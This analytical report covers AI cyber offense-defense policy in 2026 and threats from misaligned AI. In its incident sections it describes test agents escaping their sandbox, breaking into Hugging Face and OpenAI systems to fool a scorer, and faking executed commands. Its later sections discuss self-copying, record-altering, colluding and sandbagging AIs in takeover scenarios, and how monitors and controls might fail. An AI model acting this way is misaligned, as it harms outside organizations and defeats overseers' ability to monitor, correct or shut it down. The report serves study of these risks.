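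She objects that defenders need the same ability to find flaws, review code and judge how serious an attack is, and that they are usually short of staff and money. A small public agency, unlike a bank, can't hire people to make up for a tool it can't get. She cites the encryption controls of the 1990s as a warning, but the comparison is weak for a tool that also helps attackers. Her company would also lose business if it lost access to such models. She advises security chiefs to assume that attackers already have capable AI, which makes sense under either policy.

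Safeguards can block defenders during an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, closed models refused to help the company respond and an open one helped, according to *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies the open model as GLM-5.2. It also quotes Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, who replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case is a good reason to approve defenders in advance, so that filters don't block them during an attack, but a weaker reason to give everyone the same model.

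Other critics say the restrictions come too late. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had already closed the gap. One executive told SC Media that a frontier ability becomes available in open models "in a few weeks", though the measured lag is months. Vicens reported a stronger objection from security specialists in May, in *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated*. One of them, who had early access to Mythos, said that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle. If so, attackers had plenty of flaws to work with before April.

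The release of GLM-5.3 offered a partial test. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who favors open models, wrote in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open model in April. He thought that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that little had changed a month after its release. A run of critical disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

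His comparison has two problems. A lag of six or seven months at its release puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. And by September defenders had been using Mythos for five months, a head start they would not have had if everyone had got it in April.

*php2shell*, the security company Hacktron's account of the critical PHP flaws, gives some support to gating. Hacktron gave five models a working attack on those flaws and asked them to adapt it to a new, isolated server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The three open models failed, although GLM-5.3 had more than 20 hours. By October 26 there was no convincing public evidence of large-scale attacks. Hacktron thinks this may be partly because open models are weak and partly because it is hard to make money from stolen data. The test used only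 one server, but the result fits other evidence that open models are worse at building exploits.

### Pauses and agreements

Restricting a model's release and pausing its development give defenders different kinds of time. Suppose the best closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and open models gain it in July. Keeping the closed model from attackers gives defenders those six months to prepare. If the developer instead pauses for three months beforehand, the closed model gains the ability in April. Open models may then follow in October if they depend on copying the leader, or still in July if they don't. In the July case, the pause helps only if defenders know what is coming and prepare without the new model.

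In August 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. After more trouble with its agents in September, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, and it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Each company decided for itself when to start again. AISI published tests of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on December 1, so OpenAI's progress had not stopped for long.

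In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei went further, asking companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first of these, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, but neither promise slows development. On September 29, six companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

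On September 25, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. These talks don't limit what either country builds, but they could lead to a narrower agreement, such as one to prevent misuse by terrorists and criminals. Unofficial delegations from both countries have met since 2019, and Brookings published essays by their members on whether the two governments could cooperate against such misuse. The governments may find this easier to agree on than the pace of their own research, because neither gains if these groups get dangerous AI.

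The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Neither law sets a general limit on how capable a model may be or bans publishing its parameters. The United States still had no equivalent federal requirement in mid-November, when Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, proposed that Congress create a system for reporting AI incidents. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, had complained in April in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that without government oversight the public was at the mercy of individual chief executives, and this was still largely true at the end of the year.

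### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The government could lift its controls on Mythos within weeks, but nobody could have reversed an open release, because people would have kept their copies. AISI therefore calls the risk of misuse from a highly capable open model persistent and irreversible.

This makes one kind of error about the offense-defense balance costlier than the other. Suppose, to use invented figures, that publishing a model is worth 10 if it favors defenders and costs 100 if it favors attackers. Waiting six months reduces the benefit to 6 but reveals which is true, so the developer can keep a dangerous model closed. If p is the probability that the model favors attackers, waiting is better when:

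6 × (1 − p) > 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

That holds whenever p is above about 4%. A developer who was 90% sure that the model favored defenders should still wait.

The argument weakens if somebody else will soon publish an equally capable model. An early release then only brings the harm forward, and the first developer might add 10 units of harm instead of 100. In that case, waiting is better only when p is above about 29%. Lambert made a similar point when he described a leaked Mythos as an acceleration of existing trends. But each developer can point to the others as an excuse, and Shevlane and Dafoe reject that excuse.

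Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a hospital loses its patients' records because it couldn't get a model good enough to find the flaw, a later release won't bring them back. The calculation also assumes that six months will be enough to learn whether the model helps attackers or defenders more, which requires someone to test it against defended systems during that time. Giving vetted defenders early access reduces the harm from waiting and produces some of the evidence.

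The White House's other voluntary framework, for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models, covers some closed models. It reportedly did not cover open ones as of August, according to The Next Web.

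## Incidents with autonomous AI agents in 2026

Restricting a model's release keeps outside attackers from using it, but it doesn't stop the model from attacking someone while its developer is testing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can run programs and take many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

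### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its public models have, to measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that some of these may be impossible.

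METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, investigated at OpenAI's request. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to write to one another through a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

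According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and 13. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They also copied private code and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

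Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to work out the answer to any task. In their written reasoning, the agents expressed concern that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers and fail them for cheating. Most of those that joined the attack seemed to be looking for information that would help them fool the scorer, rather than for the answers themselves. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

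Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" but reasoned that it might produce the solution. Another refused to take part after concluding that a fellow agent's activity was malicious, according to the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's two accounts give these dates:

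| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet from training runs that were not supposed to have access to it | An OpenAI team noticed at about this time |
| June 27 | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated an alert but let the test continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the shared software store until it failed | OpenAI took the store offline, made repairs and restarted the tests |
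| July 8 | Got back onto the internet by another route | |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week |
| July 16 | Were also targeting OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research servers | An alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
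| July 20 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 23–29 | | OpenAI shut down the model family, including a copy it had missed |

OpenAI took 23 days from the June alert to connect its agents with the attack. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The two companies made the connection only after OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

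Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack on its servers. It uses AI to sort security alerts and credits this system with flagging the break-in. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the system did not raise the alerts' priority or connect them during the attack. The agents gained most of their access over a weekend. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

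Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12, and they don't know why, so detection may not be the only reason the attack ended. Hugging Face then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords.

### An open model reads the logs

Hugging Face had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done. It first sent the material to leading closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

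Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen passwords and separate real damage from false trails. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It also didn't have to send the stolen passwords outside its own systems, which would have been an advantage even if the closed models had processed its requests.

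Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the case shows open models help defenders and "thus increase safety". He thinks developers should worry less about making models safe and more about whether people use them responsibly, and he accuses some closed-model companies of stoking fear to hold back open competitors.

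Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that AI defense matches AI offense as long as safeguards don't get in defenders' way. He expects sophisticated attackers to obtain capable models whatever the rules are, so he thinks policymakers should ask whether defenders can get them too. He opposes restrictions on Chinese open models and says GLM-5.2 "succeeded in defusing the danger".

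That last claim goes further than Hugging Face's own account. The company used GLM-5.2 to analyze the full record of an attack that had already happened. A quick analysis helps a victim find every stolen password before someone uses it again, but it didn't keep the agents out. To prevent more of the attack, Hugging Face would have had to repair two unknown flaws in how it processed uploaded datasets, or remove the 14 working user passwords that the agents found in a public dataset. An open model might help with either job, but the July case doesn't show whether it would, because nobody had tried it.

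The case supports the first half of Ng's sentence better than the second. Hugging Face saved days of work and kept its data private, but whether open models increase safety overall also depends on how much they help attackers. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the logs even though it was several months behind the leading closed models at hacking. A country could therefore ensure that defenders have a capable open model while still delaying the publication of stronger ones.

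Hugging Face said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose and test, before an attack, a model they can run themselves. SANS, which trains security staff, agrees and says that a process for requesting exceptions to a provider's safeguards is no substitute. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own hardware and experts. A small clinic would probably have to hire a security firm that keeps such a model ready.

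The attackers' model was closed. Keeping its parameters private did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents got out during OpenAI's own tests. But it did let OpenAI shut the model down, stop its training and lock away the copies between July 23 and 29, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done. OpenAI expects open models to reach similar abilities soon.

### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have stopped it?

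After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its agents attack systems outside their task. In preliminary results, adding the instructions and software used in its products cut this tendency by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also tried its "auto-review" feature on records of the July attack. This feature uses a second AI model to check risky actions before the agent carries them out, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

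These figures suggest that OpenAI's customers were much less likely to see such behavior than its researchers were. But the figures come from the company's tests of its own products, run after it knew what had gone wrong. The instructions also don't work if a user removes them, and anyone running an open-weight model can do that.

Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the records they examined, an agent had made it look as if it ran one command when it had run another. The examples they saw were small trials that were easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the records its monitors ultimately see. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, says that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The same trick could still mislead a reviewer who relied on those records.

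Investigating the attack also took a lot of AI. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI analyzing roughly 1,300 records. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Other agents that got out of bounds

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a model used only internally, and the incidents went back to April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. As in OpenAI's case, a test meant to be harmless had a path to the outside world.

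The UK AI Security Institute ran agents 122 times with access to the live internet. During these runs, the maintainer of an open-source project received malicious code and rejected it. Maintainers check proposed changes whoever sends them, so this defense required no knowledge of AI. A patient attacker can get past it, however. In 2024 an engineer discovered, partly by luck, a backdoor that someone had added to the compression tool XZ Utils after about two years of helpful contributions. The defense also depends on maintainers having time to read what they receive, and AI-generated reports already take up much of that time.

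An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and months passed before anyone reported the incident. A victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't replace passwords or warn the people affected, so such a delay can undo the benefit of good defensive tools.

The table shows what stopped the agents in each case. It lists the attack on Hugging Face separately from the one on OpenAI's own network because different defenses ended them.

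| Case | What stopped the agents | Was the defense AI? | Would it work on a human attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's servers | Staff closed the flaws and replaced passwords; many runs had already ended | Partly, since AI sorted the alerts | Yes |
| OpenAI's network | A monitoring alert, after which staff ended the tests and shut down the model | Not mainly | The alert would, but nobody can switch off a person |
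| Anthropic's three organizations | Unclear | Unclear | Sealing the tests properly would have helped only against agents under test |
| AISI's live-internet runs | A maintainer rejected the code | No | Usually |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

In the cases where the defense is known, AI alone never stopped an agent. In *When the attacker is an AI agent*, the security company Sophos calls the Hugging Face attack early evidence that measures that work against human attackers also work against AI agents. Sophos sells such measures, but some details of the attack support its claim. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol used a stolen password to look for wider access at Hugging Face, but the system refused because the password didn't allow it. Other agents got much further by exploiting previously unknown flaws, which ordinary updates can't fix.

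Planting fake passwords and fake servers is an inexpensive defense that may work especially well on agents. SANS recommends it because agents can't easily tell the fakes from real ones, and any attempt to use a fake is a clear sign of an intruder. In the July attack, by contrast, each signal from the early probing was too weak to trigger a response.

### How much a few incidents can prove

These cases show that AI agents can break into real companies without anyone telling them to, but not how often this happens. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, but the tasks were unusually hard, the working times were very long and the safeguards were switched off. A rate calculated from those tests would be a poor estimate for agents in ordinary use.

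Most of what is known also comes from the companies involved. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later updated its first report to say that the agents had used four accounts on outside services. He doesn't count this against the company, since it made the changes openly. The outside investigators had generous access to the agents' records, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside their remit. The evidence is therefore stronger on what the agents did than on how well OpenAI's defenses worked, and the defenses matter more for the offense-defense balance. Hugging Face's account is a partial check on OpenAI's, because the two companies independently found matching passwords and addresses.

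METR has called for independent investigations that would also establish which safeguards were running and whether a company's planned fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One LessWrong commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, with the access guaranteed by law if necessary.

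The agents' aims also limit what these incidents can teach. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents collected passwords and gained access because these might help them pass a test, and nothing in the reports suggests that they were trying to take control of either company for its own sake.

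Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, finds the case alarming anyway. Speaking only for herself, she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She bases this impression on behavior she had not expected. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

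The agents were also conspicuous. They crashed the software store they were using and passed their commands through a public dataset, yet OpenAI took weeks to understand what they were doing. An agent that needed to stay hidden would have had reason to avoid both mistakes, so it would probably take longer to catch.

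## Whether defenses would hold against misaligned AI

OpenAI could shut down the model behind the Hugging Face break-in because it controlled the copies and the agents, as far as investigators could tell, were only trying to pass a test. A misaligned AI with lasting goals of its own would have reason to hide and to resist being switched off. Nobody has reported such an AI, so the debate relies on scenarios, analogies and the behavior of weaker models.

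Threats may not deter a misaligned AI the way prison deters criminals, because an AI that expects its developer to replace it in a few months may have nothing to lose. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) argues that such an AI might therefore attack with little chance of success instead of waiting until it was sure to win. It might also misjudge its chances. A premature attack would help defenders in one respect, because it would be easier to stop and would warn everyone else.

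An AI can also copy itself. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario set in 2027, the US president orders a company to shut down a misaligned AI called Agent-4. Agent-4 copies itself onto cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud services. It then publishes its own parameters and offers its help to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen of them start using it. After that, nobody can recall it, just as nobody can recall an open-weight model.

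The AI may even have helped build the defenses. Agent-4 does much of its company's security work, and it uses that position to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Other AI systems may share its unwanted goals, since companies train their models with similar methods and data. If so, they would be little use for monitoring it.

### Why good AI might not stop bad AI

A common proposal is to defend against misaligned AI with aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals its developers intended. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argued that this would fail in many situations. Byrnes grants that some developers may build artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AIs that can do roughly any mental work a person can, that are both powerful and good, but argues that in many situations these could not protect everyone from the bad ones.

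He first argues that a good AGI can lose to a bad one of equal ability if causing harm is easier than preventing it. Engineered disease may be such a case.

People may also not trust a good AGI enough to let it do what defense requires. If it concluded that a rogue AI was running on a foreign company's servers and asked permission to break in and delete it, the AGI's owners couldn't easily check the claim, and acting on a false one might start an international incident. Barten and Martin describe the legal limits on such defense. An AI working for a security company could do little outside its clients' own systems. An AI police force could act only after somebody broke the law, and only on its own territory. An AI army could act abroad, but other countries might treat that as an act of war. The rogue AI could ignore all these limits. Defenders' lawful access to money, staff and the authorities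 might or might not make up for this disadvantage.

Resources are another constraint in Byrnes's argument. Even a willing and trusted AGI needs enough computing power and equipment to protect a whole society.

Preventing bad AGIs from being built would therefore be much safer. But a good AGI would probably have to interfere with other people's laboratories to do that, which its owners would be even less willing to allow.

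Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems, which leaves him with extreme measures. Governments could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. Developers could build friendly but non-corrigible AGIs, which people can't correct or switch off, and rely on them for protection. Or, after an AGI had caused a catastrophe, people could build a massive defense system against all AGIs. He thinks all of these are unlikely, because safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people would hesitate to use them aggressively, and a small mistake could be disastrous.

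The argument is most convincing for defenses that must act against somebody. An air filter, by contrast, can run without anyone's permission and without identifying an enemy. If enough defenses worked this way, it would matter much less whether people trusted a good AGI with power.

### Buterin's objection to the easy win

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the leading American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival. In one of its two endings, misaligned AIs from both countries merge into a single system, Consensus-1, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

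In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin mainly objects that the scenario gives the leader almost unlimited power while everyone else's abilities hardly change. In the scenario, AI cures cancer and aging by 2029 and covers the prairies with factories in 2030. If the strongest AI can do that, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings, so an easy victory for the leader suggests that nobody else kept up.

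This gives him a reason to want AI to spread. If several groups have capable AI, each can defend itself, and no single system can easily eliminate the rest. He thinks hostility to open-weight models and the urge to race China both become riskier, because they help one actor get far ahead. If that actor's AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would be able to resist it. But he doesn't conclude that people should speed up the most advanced AI as long as they publish it.

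His defenses would work only if local authorities outside Consensus-1's control ran physical security, Consensus-1 couldn't hack everyone's defenses at once, and it didn't dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wanted to defend themselves.

He gives most attention to hacking. He cites a fall in bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, but the trend comes from an AI-generated survey, so it is weak evidence. His better argument is that once good bug-finding AI is openly available, developers can run it before they release anything. Some bugs would remain because people's intentions are hard to state precisely or the program doesn't matter much for security, but he thinks neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive. That seems too quick, since no proof about Hugging Face's code would have removed the leaked passwords that helped the July agents get in.

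### When a partial defense deters

Buterin doesn't need the defenses to win outright. He thinks that a high chance of an attack even partly failing would discourage a powerful AI from trying. An attack is worthwhile for an AI that cares only about its own goals when:

chance of success > value of holding back ÷ value of success

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to a misaligned AI, a failed one is worth 0, and its present position, with plenty of influence and computing power, is worth 20. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 20%, so defenses that lower that chance from 90% to 15% would deter it. But if it expects its developer to delete it next month, holding back may be worth only 1, and defenses would have to push its chance of success below 1% to deter it.

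Deterrence works better on an AI that is already secure than on one that people have just caught misbehaving. The AI Futures Project adds in its scenario that an AI may be less afraid than a person. It may be willing to risk destruction for a small chance of controlling whole galaxies, while most people would choose safety.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied to Buterin point by point, and other researchers joined the discussion. He agreed that a real conflict would be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, that it is risky to build one dominant AI and hope it is aligned, and that blanket hostility to open models is a mistake.

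He also agreed that a rival company with aligned AI could prepare against any particular attack, such as a biological one. But he fears that a rival six months behind would lose anyway, because the stronger AI could think of a different attack or sabotage the preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the most advanced AI. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment to put a company more than three months behind, so the aligned AIs would tend to be the ones losing. He also expects the leader to buy, merge with or crush its competitors.

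Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI takeover, defended Buterin on timing. Building factories, robots and other physical infrastructure takes years, so he thought a six-month delay was tolerable. He took this as a reason to be happier with a world in which only one company solves alignment, and not to combine all the projects into one.

Their disagreement is largely about speed. If whatever decides the contest, such as the number of robots on each side, keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

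leader's advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If the number of robots doubles every year, a six-month lead gives the leader about 1.4 times as many as its rival, which a defender might survive. If it doubles every month, the same lead gives the leader 64 times as many, and even a three-month lead gives it eight times as many. A weapon that only the leader has discovered could decide the outcome regardless of how many robots each side has.

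In 2026 the leading closed developers were sometimes only weeks apart, while the best open-weight models trailed them by more than Kokotajlo's three months. If he is right about speed, competition between a few closed developers would preserve a balance of power better than publishing models would.

Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving the first strike from winning the war. France might make its power grid immune to hacking, he says, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. Buterin anticipates this objection and argues that security forces could stay under local control. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, doubts that American police forces could match the national military, although he thinks different companies' AIs might run different military units.

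### When AI systems share a flaw

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised a problem in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that extra rivals may not solve. In *AI 2027* the best AIs are all on the same side, so they would also design the vaccines, sensors and secure software. If one of these defenses could stop a takeover, the AIs could build it badly or not at all.

Davidson answered that people might notice an AI holding back on defensive work. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts thought of an excellent project that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect it and could train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo thought an AI could easily get away with it. Experts disagree about which projects matter, so the AI could work enthusiastically on many good ones and neglect those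 that would stop it. He conceded that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI would be in a different position, but expected the company's leaders to trust it.

Experience with honest mistakes partly supports each of them. The faulty AI-written repairs in the AI Cyber Challenge study passed automatic tests, but experts caught them. However, nobody was trying to fool those experts.

Demski also doubts that more companies would mean more variety, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data. He says that contaminated data has already made one AI act like another, but he cites no study. How often separately trained models fail in the same way matters a great deal. The table illustrates this with invented figures, in which each leading AI has a 30% chance of being misaligned. In the last column, there is a 20% chance that the industry's methods make every AI misaligned.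 If they don't, each AI still has an independent 12.5% chance of being misaligned, which keeps the total for each at 30%.

| | One AI | Five AIs, independent flaws | Five AIs, possible common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is misaligned | 30% | 83% | 59% |
| All are misaligned | 30% | 0.24% | 20% |

Byrnes thinks one out-of-control AGI could do terrible harm whatever the good ones did. On that view the first row matters, and spreading AI from one developer to five makes things much worse. If one good AI is enough to protect everyone, as Buterin hopes, the second row matters, and spreading AI helps greatly as long as the flaws are independent. If the AIs might all share a flaw, the risk never falls below 20%, however many developers there are.

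Spreading aligned AI has its own danger. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd describes a future with more and more AGIs able to improve themselves, each obeying its own user. Barten and Martin similarly conclude that the owner of an aligned AI might order it to take over, so the world could face an existential threat even after the technical problem of alignment was solved.

### Whether misaligned AIs would work together

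Finnveden expects that if every AI were misaligned, they would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they win rather than fight one another, even if they wanted different things. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 does this with the leading Chinese AI. They tie their operations so closely together that neither can seize power alone, so neither gains by betraying the other.

Davidson asked why an AI wouldn't make a deal with people instead of joining other AIs in a coup. A single defector could inform on all the rest. People can use courts and laws to make promises they intend to keep, whereas AIs planning a coup have shown one another that they lie and break rules. A good offer raises the value of holding back in the deterrence formula, so a modest defense is enough to make an attack unattractive. Some AIs might accept a small offer, if extra resources mattered less to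 them the more they had.

Finnveden supports making such offers but doesn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover, because people probably wouldn't offer a large share of future resources and at some point couldn't tell which AI was telling the truth about the others. Thane Ruthenis objected that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or trust any tool it gave them for checking the deal.

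In the scenario, the US government tests Agent-4 and a competitor's aligned AI, Elara-3, by having them examine each other. Elara-3 correctly identifies Agent-4 as misaligned, but Agent-4 has already altered its own records and raises doubts about Elara-3, so the human scientists can't be sure. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway. A defensive AI could therefore be right and still fail to convince people, though the scenario is fictional and isn't evidence of how likely that is. The scenario's main author says he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, and Kokotajlo calls the course of events a bit too optimistic.

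### What each defense depends on

Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that hunt down the wolves. Kokotajlo agrees where there is a choice, but points out that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. Whether a defense designed for criminals also works against AI depends on what it needs in order to work:

| Defense | What it needs | Human attacker | One rogue AI | Many AIs with a common flaw |
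|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Correct checks and wide installation | Works | Works if the rogue AI had no part in writing or checking it | Works if people can check it without those AIs |
| Clean air and respirators | Equipment already in place | Work against airborne disease | Work against airborne disease | Same, if the AIs can't switch the equipment off |
| Policing and deterrence | An attacker people can identify, who has something to lose | Often work | Weak once it has copied itself | Very weak, especially if AIs run the police |
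| AI guardians | Trustworthy AI that is nearly as capable as the attacker | Can work | Can work | Fail if they share the flaw |

The top two rows come closest to an ideal described in *Option control*, an essay about limiting what an AI is able to do. In that ideal, an AI has no course of action with a real chance of leading to takeover, so people are safe from takeover whatever it wants. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater, disputes many writers' assumption that a superintelligence can't be limited this way and that only another superintelligent agent could stop it. The paper points out that even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. A filter that blocks a virus will block it however intelligent the attacker is, but a more intelligent attacker might choose another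 weapon, such as drones, which filters don't stop.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* responds to the RAND work with interest but considerable doubt. Defenses at the point of attack would work against a misaligned AI, a hostile state or a criminal with an open-weight model, whereas alignment covers only the models whose developers work on it. But the safeguards that the RAND researchers find promising have already failed against people. Stuxnet got into a plant with no internet connection, and a manipulator can persuade someone to open a shielded room. The commentary also sees little sign that governments would protect weapons, water supplies and power plants in time.

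It is more hopeful about requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. An AI with a 30% chance of persuading each of five guards would have only a 0.24% chance of persuading all of them. As with five AIs, this holds only if the guards fail independently, and a convincing forged order from their commander might fool all five.

Policing has to begin with finding out who is responsible. In *Infinite Potential*, a RAND exercise, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker was one of their main needs. If people were running the rogue AI, police could arrest them, and officials could inspect the data centers it used. Once it had spread around the world, the options would be much worse. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered a high-altitude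 electromagnetic pulse, which would destroy electronics over a wide area, a shutdown of the whole internet, and specialized AI that would hunt the rogue one. He judged the hunting AI speculative and the existing tools unlikely to be reliable. The pulse and the shutdown would also cripple hospitals and power grids.

Among defenses against human misuse, improvements to software, buildings and equipment carry over most easily to misaligned AI. They are worth making anyway because they help against criminals and natural epidemics. To help against misaligned AI, though, they have to be finished before such an AI appears, and people need to be able to check them without depending on the AI they are worried about. Personal assistants and automated security teams can protect people from fraud now, but nobody should rely on them against misaligned AI without good evidence that they are aligned and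 that their flaws differ from the attacker's.

Spreading AI widely can stop one developer from dominating the rest, but it can't supply that evidence or give builders the years they need. Buterin himself says that superintelligence would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less dangerous still in 30. He thinks the least intrusive way to slow it down is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and that much of the technology for securing computers would also help inspectors verify such a treaty. Kokotajlo also wants international coordination to govern AGI, and agrees that more time would leave more room for defenses.
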